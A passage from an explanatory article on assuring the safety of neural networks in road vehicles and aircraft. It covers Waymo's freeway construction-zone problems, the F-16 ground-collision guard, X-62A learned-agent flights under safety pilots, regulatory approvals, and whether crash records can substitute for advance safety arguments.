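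A guard that only prevents collisions would not have stopped these cars, because a closed lane may be empty when a car enters it and a stopped school bus leaves room to pass. The danger is what may happen next, such as a worker stepping out from behind a truck, so the car has to recognise what the cones or flashing lights mean. Keeping the cars off freeways is more dependable than another software update, because a conventional map can enforce it.

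### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a conventional guard with a much clearer record. Since 2014 it has fitted many F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, often because the pilot has fainted in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and starts the manoeuvre when waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground. Suppose a fighter is flying at 200 m/s and takes 1.5 seconds to respond and roll upright. In a 30-degree dive, it loses about 150 metres during that time and another 140 while pulling up, so the system has to act at least 290 metres above flat ground. In a 60-degree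 dive, the system has to act at about 770 metres.

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions, because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting low-level flight. According to the developers, the system had saved more than ten pilots by the early 2020s.

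The same guard could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network, because it works regardless of why the aircraft is diving. It relies on an existing map of the ground, so it does not protect against other aircraft or a new mast missing from the map.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental control software. It carried the altitude filter described earlier. In December 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force began flying it with agents that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. In September 2023, an agent flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

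The aircraft's own software returned control from the agent to the conventional flight controls if the aircraft left set limits, and two safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time. DARPA reported that the pilots did not have to do so during the dogfights. In the first year, the team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software.

These flights show that a learned agent can do a demanding flying task inside a conventional guard, but they provide little evidence of how rarely it makes a dangerous error. Even if all 21 flights had needed no intervention, a failure probability of up to about 13% per flight would still be plausible. The software also changed over the series of flights, which makes the evidence weaker still. An airliner would also need a replacement for the safety pilots.

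### Runway and traffic detection for pilots

In civil aviation, developers have started with networks that assist a pilot. At airports without radio landing equipment, a runway detector can estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. A traffic detector can alert the pilot to small aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

A runway detector is easier to check than a pedestrian detector because runways do not move. The aircraft can compare the network's estimate with satellite navigation and a database of runway positions. If these don't match, the pilot can climb away, which is called a go-around, and then try again or fly to another airport. A go-around becomes less useful as fuel runs low, or if the weather is bad at every airport within reach.

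Traffic detection has no such database to compare with. If the network misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it, unless the display has led the pilot to look outside less often. The breast-screening readers described earlier found fewer of the cancers that their AI had missed, so a traffic detector needs testing with pilots as well as on images.

### What regulators have approved

Road vehicles and aircraft are at very different stages in adopting neural networks, partly because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while aviation authorities approve each aircraft design before it enters service.

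| Function that uses neural networks | Position in late 2026 | Who or what covers a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with cameras | In ordinary production cars | The driver |
| Learned driving with supervision | Sold as driver assistance | The driver |
| Driverless taxis on city streets | In service in several countries; Waymo's cars need state permits in California | The car's own backups, with remote staff for advice |
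| Driverless taxis on freeways | Waymo has suspended them, and California bars them | The car's own backups |
| Advice on cruising altitude | The FAA has agreed how to certify it, at level D | The pilot, who can ignore the advice |
| Runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection | Candidates for the first European approvals | The pilot |
| Flying a civil aircraft at level A or B | EASA does not yet accept such networks | Nothing approved |

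Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts to come first and traffic detection second. EASA also lists assistance to air traffic controllers among the uses developers are exploring. In all of these uses, a trained person remains in control if the network fails.

The networks in Waymo's cars have the most safety-critical role of any in the table that are in regular service. A state permit allows Waymo to operate the cars, but it does not certify that the networks meet a failure-rate target such as a SIL.

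### Can a good record replace an argument made in advance?

Supporters of the statistical approach can point out that crash records, unlike arguments made in advance, include the effects of mistakes nobody anticipated. Ullrich and colleagues add that formal safety proofs cannot be expected for such complex driving systems at this stage, and question whether a general proof is a sensible goal. They want developers to test their assumptions against data, starting in simulation and moving gradually to real roads. Delay can also cause harm, because a RAND Corporation study cited by Waymo found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

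However, a driving record takes too long to build up to justify the first journeys, so the risk to everyone on those roads needs some other justification. Human drivers would have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Waymo's cars therefore needed to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. They had driven only about 10 million by the end of 2023, three years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

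A safety record also reflects particular software driving in particular places. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, exclude freeways, and come from cities that had little snow. They do not apply to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which covers every company but cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

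Tests before deployment can at least reject a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. It showed only 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Detecting a crash rate that high takes little testing, but it would take about a million crash-free miles, in conditions that match real traffic, to show that a good system crashes no more often than people.

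Waymo says that it decides whether each software release is safe enough before deployment, and uses its crash record afterwards to check that process, not as a substitute for a safety case. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Waymo's record of 271 million miles is strong evidence for letting it continue on the city streets where it collected the data, and it would be unreasonable to ignore that record and demand a proof that nobody can supply. The record is much weaker evidence for a new type of road. Waymo had already driven well over 100 million miles on city streets when it opened its freeway service, but its cars still had the repeated incidents in construction zones. Before such an expansion, regulators could ask for a specific argument about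 the new hazards, with tests for each one. For freeways, the argument would have to cover lanes closed by cones, workers or police, and include a way to keep the car out when its network does not recognise the closure.
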